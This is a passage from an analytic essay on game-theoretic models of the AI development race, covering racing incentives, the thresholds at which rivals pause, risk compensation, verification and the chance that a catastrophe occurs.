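At a research share of 50 per cent, a month's delay removes 10.8 per cent of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 per cent through longer exposure, for a net benefit of about 8.3 per cent. This lowers the total hazard of 1.386 by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. A full month's pause at the start would remove more hazard because the models in use then are still fairly safe, whereas slower research throughout spreads the extra time over the whole period, including its dangerous end.

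In this scenario, each extra month of delay is worth less than the last, so developers slow down until another month would gain them no more than they would lose by waiting. Gan calls that point the hurdle, and it depends on who decides and what they stand to lose.

### Three hurdles

Suppose first that a common speed limit delays all three developers by a month. The industry's hazard falls by *V*. The developers also receive their profits a month later, which costs them the monthly discount rate, *r*, set by Gan at 0.25 per cent, or 3 per cent a year. One of the three still wins the prize, so together they lose nothing from the contest. They accept the delay if *V* is at least *r*.

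If each of *N* developers chooses for itself but the prize is awarded by lottery, speed doesn't affect who wins. A developer that waits a month alone reduces only the hazard from its own models, which is 1/*N* of the industry's. It gains *V*/*N* and loses *r*, so it waits only if *V* is at least *Nr*, or 0.75 per cent. Its two rivals each gain *V*/*N* as well but lose nothing, as in any public-goods problem. The difference between *Nr* and *r* comes from the hazard externality, the part of the risk added by a developer's speed that it doesn't count because others bear it.

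When speed can win the prize, waiting alone also lowers a developer's chance of winning. Gan gives developer *i*, which arrives after *T*ᵢ months, a probability of winning of

*p*ᵢ = *e*^(−κ*T*ᵢ) / (*e*^(−κ*T*₁) + … + *e*^(−κ*T*ₙ))

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a month's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, instead of one third. Latecomers can still win, for example because customers switch to a later model.

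Each developer also has a value that it keeps whoever wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Call this 1. The prize is worth 3, so a developer level with its rivals expects 1 + 3/3, or 2. If it alone waits a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. It now expects 1.95, which is 2.5 per cent less. With 0.25 per cent for discounting, the month costs it 2.75 per cent. Since it gains only a third of *V*, the value of a month has to be three times that, or about 8.3 per cent, before it will wait. The general condition is

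*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. The three hurdles lead to very different speeds:

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

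The three developers would choose the 69 months if they cared only about their joint profits. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, they would choose a research share of 7.7 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

Computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06 per cent would exceed all the computing power a developer had at the start. The calculation assumes that developers keep buying chips at the same rate for almost six years while their models barely improve. If their investors lost patience, the slow path would take even longer.

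### How much of the hurry the prize explains

The risk under racing is 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality then closes the rest.

Ending the contest accounts for less of the gap in risk when the order is reversed. If each developer must first count all the hazard from its own research while the contest continues, the hurdle falls to 2.75 per cent a month, the research share to 3.1 per cent and the risk to 33 per cent. Ending the contest then reduces the risk to 6 per cent, a drop equal to 39 per cent of the original gap. The average share over the two orders is 65 per cent.

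The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of the 8.25 points in the racing hurdle. The hazard externality alone would add 0.5 points, and the contest alone would add 2.5. The other 5 points arise only when both are present, because a developer that counts a third of the hazard needs three times the hazard reduction to make up for any private loss, including worse odds of winning. Removing either force first eliminates those 5 points, so neither 91 nor 39 per cent is the contest's true share.

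Either force alone would produce a much slower race, with research shares of 0.33 and 3.1 per cent instead of 50. In this scenario, the ordinary theory of public goods therefore explains little of the speed without the prize. But the externality here is only the harm that three companies do to one another. The model's common rule leaves out everyone else on Earth, whose losses from a catastrophe would be thousands of times larger than the companies' own. A rule made for the public would include those losses, along with the cures and products that a delay postpones. The speed it would allow depends on questions about future people and safety research on which Jones, Bostrom and their critics disagree.

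### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the main numbers rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the research share of 50 per cent is an assumption. Gan then set κ so that racing developers would choose that share. The model reproduces an 18-month race because he fitted it to one, so the match is not evidence that a prize drives real developers.

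Gan calculates the contest's part of the hurdle by subtraction. A month is worth 8.3 per cent at the assumed speed. Discounting and the hazard externality explain 0.75 percentage points of that, and Gan attributes the other 7.5 to the contest. This remainder would also include anything else that makes developers hurry, such as fear of China or a belief that the danger is small. The fit also cannot separate the size of the prize from the advantage of arriving early, because only their product affects the hurdle.

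The developers' own view of the risk may matter most. If they put the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 10 per cent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 per cent to them, less than the 0.75 per cent they would require without a contest. They would then put more than half of their computing power into research even if a lottery decided the prize. The same is true for any estimate below about 11.8 per cent, and the median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 5 and 10 per cent. Those answers were not about an 18-month race at full speed, which the same researchers might consider more dangerous. Still, if a company's leaders share the researchers' median estimates, those estimates are enough to explain its pace without a prize for arriving first.

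Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, again fitting κ so that developers race at 50 per cent:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month when racing | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
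| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. The fitted contest is also very mild, accounting for only about 1 percentage point of the 1.7 per cent racing hurdle. This implies that a full year's head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 12 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly customers moved between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, although lasting leadership may depend less on timing than a quarter's sales do. If the contest is stronger than this, developers who believe the risk is 25 per cent would race even faster than Gan assumes.

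The results are sensitive to κ. If κ is half as large as in the main scenario, developers use 8 per cent of their computing power for research and the risk falls to 49 per cent. If it is twice as large, they use 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 per cent.

Another weakness is that the results depend on the length of the takeoff period. Gan reports that median forecasts for it run from 9 to 18 months, so the main scenario is at the slow end. Below about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle on a research share of 50 per cent. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of exposure adds more risk and delay achieves less. In the 9-month case, a developer whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. If κ is held at 0.075, developers go as fast as possible when the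 period is 9 or 12 months. With a 36-month period, they settle on a research share of 33 per cent, and the risk is 66 per cent. Removing the contest first still closes about 91 per cent of the gap at every length, as long as full speed carries a 75 per cent risk.

### How many rivals there are, and how far apart

In the main version of Gan's model, the race speeds up as the number of developers grows. Two developers have a hurdle of 5.0 per cent a month and put 11 per cent of their computing power into research. Three have a hurdle of 8.3 per cent and put in 50 per cent, and four have a hurdle of 10.6 per cent and put in the maximum of 95 per cent. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two developers to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Each additional developer reduces the share of the hazard that each developer counts and adds a rival who might win the prize.

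This version assumes that a newcomer adds nothing to the industry's hazard at a given speed. If each developer adds its own fixed hazard, the competitive pressure to speed up is strongest with three developers, and each developer may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

Polborn, one of the three economists who found the critical number of companies, had earlier reached a different result (Polborn 2025). In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it goes beyond an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. How reckless they can be in equilibrium depends only on the most reckless of them. So going from one developer to two may matter more than going from three to four, and a merger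 that leaves the most reckless company in the race might not help. More rivals plausibly mean more danger, but that depends on how the danger arises.

How far apart the competitors are matters, as well as how many there are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states competing to be the first to deploy a technology that would give one of them a strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge grows by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology becomes safe. Until then, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, while losing the race lowers the loser's utility by the level of enmity between the states, which is less than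 1.

In this model, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one when enmity is moderate or the lagging state has little chance of winning with its current technology. The lagging state then waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But if losing would be terrible and its inferior technology has a fair chance of success, it gambles on that technology at once. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance from technology it understands better. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

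### How racers spend a gain in safety

If safety research makes fast development less dangerous, developers in a race may respond by going faster. In Gan's main scenario, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if speed stayed the same. But with less hazard left to remove, each month of delay removes slightly less of it, so waiting is no longer worthwhile for a racing developer. The three developers therefore speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent, which offsets about a quarter of the gain. When Gan tries larger improvements, up to a doubling of productivity, the faster pace offsets between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

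Doing more safety research has a similar effect. If all three developers had to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, they would also increase their research share to 75 per cent, taking the extra computing power from customers. The risk would still fall, from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be about 4 per cent.

If safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, a month of delay never becomes valuable enough to make a racing developer slow down. All three developers go at full speed, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 89 per cent. Racing developers in this model are therefore better off with good safety research, even though they lose some of its benefit by going faster.

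Stafford and colleagues show that the response can be larger than the original gain. They call this risk compensation, because people take more risks when each one is smaller. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful technology at every stage if an attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above about 20 per cent, they can settle on a much safer strategy, in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and they deploy only the weaker version if they draw level before the technology is safe.

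Suppose that a discovery cuts the risk of an attempt with the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent. With the example's other values unchanged, the chance that a race with one state ahead ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17. This is because the discovery lowers the risk enough for the states to start using the most powerful version, which they had avoided out of fear, but leaves most of the danger in place. To make the race as safe as before, research would have to bring the risk of an attempt below 4 per cent. These figures are for the safest equilibrium in each case, so better coordination between the two states would not help unless it changed what they stood to gain.

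A partial safety improvement is most dangerous when rivals are not very hostile. At an enmity of 0.6, states keep using their most powerful technology at higher levels of risk, so making it safer more often just makes the race safer. But in this model, more hostility never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it.

A safety discovery can increase overall risk if it prompts states that were holding back to start racing, as in the example. Gan's developers lose only part of the safety gain because they are already racing and the discovery makes them go somewhat faster. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a partial result until they have reduced the risk much further, or first make a less powerful version safe, so that states have a better option than the most dangerous one.

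## When it is in a rival's interest to hold back

The two states in Stafford and colleagues' model hold back while they consider a technology too dangerous and may start deploying it once the danger falls. A simpler game shows how high the danger must be for rivals to hold back. Two rivals, which can be countries or companies, each decide whether to build superintelligence or wait. If both wait, each gets 0. If either builds, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe, in which each side loses *D*. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses 1. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk is still *q* because only the winner's system matters.

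### The threshold

A side whose rival waits gets 0 by waiting too. By building, it can expect to gain (1 − *q*)*W* and lose *qD*. It therefore prefers to wait when *q* is above

*q*\* = *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 1 and *D* is 20, a catastrophe is twenty times as bad as winning is good, and the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

Suppose the risk is 3 per cent. A side that builds alone expects 0.97 − 0.6, or 0.37, while its rival expects −0.97 − 0.6, or −1.57. If both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each expects −0.6.

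| Risk of 3 per cent | Second side waits | Second side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First side waits** | 0, 0 | −1.57, 0.37 |
| **First side builds** | 0.37, −1.57 | −0.6, −0.6 |

Each side does better by building whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 20 per cent, the payoffs are different:

| Risk of 20 per cent | Second side waits | Second side builds |
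|---|---|---|
| **First side waits** | 0, 0 | −4.8, −3.2 |
| **First side builds** | −3.2, −4.8 | −4, −4 |

Each side now does best by waiting if its rival waits (0 against −3.2), but still does best by building if its rival builds (−4 against −4.8). The game has become a stag hunt, so an agreement to wait could hold if each side trusted the other to keep it.

The August 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes this argument in reply to people who think a race is unavoidable, one of whom it quotes as saying that "there is no pause button". They argue that the loser could not retaliate by building its own superintelligence, and that nobody could enforce a treaty. According to the essay, if one side waits, the other does better to wait too once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends only on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. The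 threshold is 50 per cent if the two are equal, 10 per cent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses to a rival that waits.

The essay treats a ratio of 9 as conservative, which is reasonable for a government that counts its citizens' lives. A company may have a much lower ratio. If it is worth $1 trillion, would gain another $1 trillion by winning, and counts only its own value, its threshold is 50 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, two such companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments were in a stag hunt. The governments would then have reason to agree on a limit that the companies could not keep to on their own. The people who run a company would also be risking their own lives, which would lower its threshold.

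The game also leaves out benefits that both sides would get from safe AI whoever built it, such as cures for diseases. If these were worth 1 to each side, the threshold would rise to 2/22, or 9.1 per cent. At a risk of 3 per cent, each side would then expect 0.37 if both built, compared with 0 if both waited. Game theorists call this deadlock, because both sides prefer mutual defection and there is nothing to negotiate. But a pause usually only delays such benefits, so both sides would still get most of their value.

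### How much trust restraint requires

Being above the threshold makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. With *W* at 1, building improves a side's expected result in the contest by 1 − *q* whatever the rival does. Against a rival that waits, it turns a draw into a win, and against one that builds, it turns a certain loss into an even chance. Building adds to the danger only if the rival would have waited, so its expected cost is *pqD*. Waiting is the better choice when

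*p* > (1 − *q*)/(*qD*)

| Risk of catastrophe | How likely the rival must be to wait |
|---|---|
| 3% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% |

The game becomes a different type at 4.8 per cent, but restraint is still fragile just above that point. At 5 per cent, a side that was 90 per cent sure its rival would hold back would still do better to build.

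Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start by assuming, as people who favour racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. They argue that only a sudden leap in AI could give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also make a loss of control or an attack by a frightened rival more likely, so they conclude that racing becomes more dangerous as the military advantage at stake grows.

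The paper's payoff table doesn't quite match this argument. In the table, a country that cooperates while its rival defects gets 2 and the defector gets 0, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival did. Swapping those two numbers gives the game the paper describes. Each country then gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so.

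Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could race despite a large risk of extinction. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Building is then the smaller risk, so it builds. It would wait if it were confident that the chance of China building was below 10 per cent.

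Fear of losing still matters, because it raises the trust required even though it doesn't change the threshold. If a rival's victory meant a loss of 20 in the two-player game instead of 1, a side facing a 20 per cent risk would have to think its rival at least 72 per cent likely to wait, up from 20 per cent, before waiting itself. Political leaders who say defeat would be as bad as extinction therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even when both sides would be better off with one.

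### Choosing a pace

Countries may be choosing how fast to build superintelligence, not whether to build it at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, model that choice. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to arrive gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Countries that choose the same pace have even chances, but one that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates arrives first with a probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

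(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if the left side is smaller than *c*. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. The better odds are worth a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, which is 2. If the added danger costs 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it costs 3, each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it. Each then expects 6, compared with 3 if both accelerate.

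Restraint is less demanding here because a country that paces itself keeps an even chance of the prize if its rival does the same. In the example, the difference between winning and losing is 8, but a country gains only 2 by accelerating while its rival paces itself. This choice between pacing and accelerating is closer to what supporters of pacing propose than a choice between building and never building.

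However, income earned before AGI arrives can undo the agreement. In another version of RAND's model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and countries collect some return in each round until it does. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and each country fixes its pace in advance. With a cost of 3, a country that accelerates alone expects to be 1 worse off when AGI arrives. But an average of nine rounds pass first, so accelerating is worthwhile if it earns the country about 0.11 extra in each. The same calculation applies to companies, which earn much of their revenue from recent models. They might break an agreement to increase next quarter's sales even if they thought the final prize was not worth the risk.

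*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that leads to mutual sabotage. In Root's models, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike make the competition worse, but a cumulative existential risk could make cooperation possible.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

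All these games treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one country a lead. Each country either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to take full precautions, which removes the risk but slows it down. A country that pauses can still win. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries *C*. They find four cases, depending on how large *C* is and how far ahead the leader is:

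- **Preemption:** both countries race.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses but the laggard races.

The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and even a small lead matters a lot. It gives the values of *C* that produce each result, for equal countries and for a leader that would win 90 per cent of the time if it and its rival chose the same pace.

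| Result | Equal countries | Leader with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Both pause if each trusts the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

Subversion arises, for example, when *C* is 2. If both countries race, the leader wins 90 per cent of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 67 per cent, but the risk falls to 5 per cent because only the laggard cuts corners. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.47 to 0.57, so it pauses. The laggard races because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.18 rather than the 0.10 it would get by pausing.

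The leader's restraint removes two-thirds of the risk, but it also gives the laggard a chance to win. The leader is already taking every precaution, so persuading it to be more careful would not help. The laggard would hold back only if it put *C* above 3.7 or had less to gain by winning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a race that continues over time. The leader races until its capabilities are a chosen distance ahead of safety work and then pauses, while the follower keeps racing.

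Subversion cannot happen in the simple game, because a side that waits while its rival builds is certain to lose and does nothing to lower the risk. Here, a leader that pauses may still win, and its victory would be safe. The assumption that full precautions remove all the risk makes pausing look especially attractive. Roussel and colleagues' "moratorium" is closer to a careful race, because somebody may build superintelligence during it.

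When countries are less certain who will win, cutting corners gains them less. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, equal countries can agree to pause once *C* reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6, and both pause even without trust once *C* reaches 2.2 instead of 8.9. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite public letters by AI researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but a government can set up an institute without thinking that a catastrophe would be even twice as bad as winning would be good. The 15 per cent risk is also their own judgement, based on surveys of researchers in which the median estimate for extinction is often around 5 per cent. They reason that other permanent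 disasters are more likely than extinction.

### Why a greater danger may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Two rivals are close to being able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, the system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

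- **Leader:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)*D*

The leader and the follower suffer equally in a catastrophe, so (1 − π)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels when a rival compares them. Leading is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose deployment costs 1 and the system is safe with a probability of 80 per cent. Each rival then wants to deploy first if a safe system is worth more than 1.25. If a catastrophe costs 20, deploying has a positive expected value only if a safe system is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If a safe system is worth 3, a rival expects −2.6 from deploying first and −4 from letting the other do so, so it deploys even though it expects to lose. If a catastrophe cost 100, the suicide region would extend from 1.25 to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't change the incentive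 to go first, but it makes more of the resulting deployments irrational for the two rivals together.

The same cancellation occurs in the two-player game when the rival is going to build anyway:

| | If the rival builds | If the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from building | −*qD* | (1 − *q*) − *qD* |
| Payoff from waiting | −(1 − *q*) − *qD* | 0 |
| Advantage of building | 1 − *q* | (1 − *q*) − *qD* |

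In the first column, where the rival builds, −*qD* appears whether a side builds or waits, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the second column, where the rival waits, it appears only if the side builds. At a risk of 20 per cent, raising *D* from 20 to 200 leaves the advantage of building at 0.8 if the rival builds, but lowers it from −3.2 to −39.2 if the rival waits.

Tan's result and the threshold are therefore both correct, but they describe different parts of one game. The rivals in Tan's model are in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, where each builds because the other will. Tan makes a similar distinction, noting that countries in RAND's model choose before a race begins, whereas in his the race is already under way and each side takes its rival's acceleration as given. A larger catastrophe does not get rivals out of the bad equilibrium, but it makes the good equilibrium more attractive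 and lowers the trust they need to reach it.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still has some effect, because a system that is less likely to be safe is less likely to deliver the prize. If the chance of safety in the example fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the rivals would wait until the prize was worth 2 instead of 1.25. This effect is weak, but it counts against Tan's broader claim that higher risk does not deter rivals.

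Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the destruction a war would bring is a reason to hold back. Choosing not to deploy AGI gives a country no such protection if its rival deploys it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that the race does resemble the decision to use nuclear weapons, in which each side refrains as long as the other does. This comparison works if both sides can refrain from building AI, but not if one is certain to go ahead.

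The disagreement also affects what to expect from a limited AI disaster. Tan predicts that such a "warning shot" would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the players' estimate of *D*. His remedies, liability and sharing the prize, change the payoffs instead. But a disaster could also change what each side expects the other to do. If it raised both sides' estimate of *q* from 3 to 20 per cent, and each knew this about the other, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt in which cooperation needed little trust. OpenAI and Anthropic paused briefly after their security incidents, but this is only weak evidence that a government would hold back when a decisive advantage was within reach.

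### Whether both sides can wait

The case against relying on restraint is strongest when neither side can check what the other is doing or respond in time. *Why I think pause is impossible* argues that the first superintelligence could end the competition permanently, so a country that was cheated might have no later chance to retaliate. Rivals would have to trust each other before that point, and a government that misjudged its rival could not correct the mistake.

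Katzke and Futerman answer that verification need not be perfect. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, so that a country should wait if its rival is at least 45 per cent likely to be waiting. The country initially thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival has a secret project, so it should build. Inspectors who would find such a project 80 per cent of the time then search and find nothing. The chance of a secret project falls to about 23 per cent, and the chance that the rival is waiting rises to about 77 per cent, so the country should now wait. If the risk were 5 per cent, the same inspection would not be enough, because the country would need to be 95 per cent sure that its rival was waiting.

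It is unclear how well inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need very large data centres, which satellites can see. They cite Coe and Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. This makes an agreement covering all military AI unlikely, since general-purpose systems have both civilian and military uses. A superintelligence project should be easier to distinguish, especially if governments keep it separate from the computers their armed forces use. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would become harder if developers could train superintelligence on scattered computers or with much less computing power.

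*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that could prove what their owners use them for. It accepts that nobody could conclusively prove that governments have no secret data centres. But relatively few companies hold the vast majority of the most powerful chips, so a census could probably account for nearly all of those chips. Whether that is enough depends on how many chips a secret project would need.

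Monitoring may also work better early than late. Tan expects a leader to slow down if it can see that its rival is years from deploying anything. But a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and preparing to race can have a similar effect. In the two-player game, a country that builds up its capacity "just in case" lowers its rival's estimate of *p*, perhaps below the level at which the rival would wait. Each additional developer able to build superintelligence makes it less likely that all of them will hold back.

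### Whether a second developer adds risk

Tan's result also depends on the danger being the same whether one side builds or both do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests this assumption. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. In the paper's model, each of two players decides whether to start such a process. Starting one gives that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage of *r* to both players.

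If the damage adds up, two processes do twice as much damage as one. A player that starts a process gains 1 and adds *r* to its own expected damage, whatever the other player does. If *r* is ¼, both start and both are better off than if neither had. If *r* is ¾, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains a net ¼ by starting a process but loses ¾ from the other's. If *r* is 1½, neither would start a process even if the other did.

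If such processes are either all disastrous or all harmless, the damage does not add up, and an *r* of 1½ gives a stag hunt instead. Conitzer compares this to two people who rent halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other did not. But if one lights candles every night, a flammable house will burn down anyway, so the other may as well enjoy candlelight too. Conitzer thinks two sensible tenants would both light candles only out of habit, for example if they had always lit small ones and the shop began selling only very large ones. AI developers may similarly expect one another to press on because they always have, even though the danger has changed.

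If two companies use the same flawed safety method, both systems may fail for the same reason, and the second adds little risk, but if catastrophes come from separate accidents, the risks mostly add up. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. RAND's model assumes that one country's acceleration creates all the danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second country's acceleration added more danger.

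A small increase in the total risk from a second project can be enough to make holding back the better choice. At a risk of 20 per cent in the two-player game, building when the rival also builds brings an advantage of 0.8 over waiting. With *D* at 20, a second project that raised the total risk by 4 percentage points would cancel that advantage. If it raised the risk by more, a side should wait even when it knows its rival will build. Two independent projects, each with a 20 per cent risk, have a combined risk of 36 per cent, far above the 24 per cent threshold. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, because if *D* were 200, an increase of only 0.4 percentage points would cancel the advantage.

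But added risk can also give each side a reason to make threats. Suppose the risk is 3 per cent if one side builds alone, but 10 per cent if both build, because racing makes them careless. Each side then expects −2 if both build, −1.57 if it alone waits and 0.37 if it alone builds. Each wants to build if the other waits, and to wait if the other builds. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A side could win by convincing its rival that it will never stop, so both have reason to make commitments they may later regret. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI under the assumptions of their model, in which a second country's acceleration adds no danger.

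### Whether the two sides agree on the risk

So far, both sides have used the same value of *q*. Suppose instead that one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, and each knows the other's estimate. The first will build whatever the other does. The second would prefer that both waited, but it knows that its rival won't. It expects a payoff of −4 from building and −4.8 from waiting, so it builds too. An agreement can hold only if both sides' estimates are above the threshold, so the more optimistic side decides the outcome.

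Uncertainty about a rival's estimate can cause the same harm. Two governments might both put the risk at 10 per cent, which is well above the threshold. But if each thinks there is more than a 55 per cent chance that the other puts it at 3 per cent, each should build. Sharing evidence about the danger could then change their behaviour without changing either side's estimate, because each would learn that the other was worried too.

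The two sides may also disagree about whose system is safer. Tan shows that the size of the catastrophe, *D*, then matters to the decision again, but as a reason to hurry. If a side thinks its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, it gains an extra *D*(π₁ − π₂) by going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium.

Even a side that thinks it is safer than its rival can do better if both wait. Suppose each side puts its own risk at 15 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent. Building while the rival waits would give it a payoff of −2.15, so it prefers to wait if the rival does. But to choose waiting, it must think its rival is at least 38 per cent likely to wait. That threshold would be 28 per cent if it put both risks at 15 per cent, and 20 per cent if it put both at 20 per cent. The saviour premium is therefore a reason to beat a rival that is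 already racing, but only a weak justification for starting a race.

Some leaders' statements about the risk suggest that they are above the threshold. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". China's president, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, but the essay notes that this is hard to interpret. Even an honest estimate of the risk doesn't show how a leader weighs a catastrophe against winning, which we would need to know to calculate that leader's threshold.

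Rivals also cannot take each other's warnings about AI risk at face value. A government that privately puts the risk at 3 per cent gains if its rival waits, so it has a reason to exaggerate its concern. A pause is better evidence of concern when whoever pauses loses sales or a lead, because someone who was only pretending to worry would be less willing to accept that loss.

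## Whether rivals can keep each other to a slower pace over time

If companies chose only once between building and waiting, neither could respond to what the other did. But they set their pace month by month and can speed up again if a rival fails to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh recount this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In September they asked, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when companies that care only about profit could hold one another to a safe pace without a government's help.

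### Speed, safety and profit

In their game, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for progress in alignment research and in the institutions that oversee AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A hazard exists only when the more capable firm's capability is above the safety level, and it may grow as the gap widens. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing technology stays dangerous until safety catches up.

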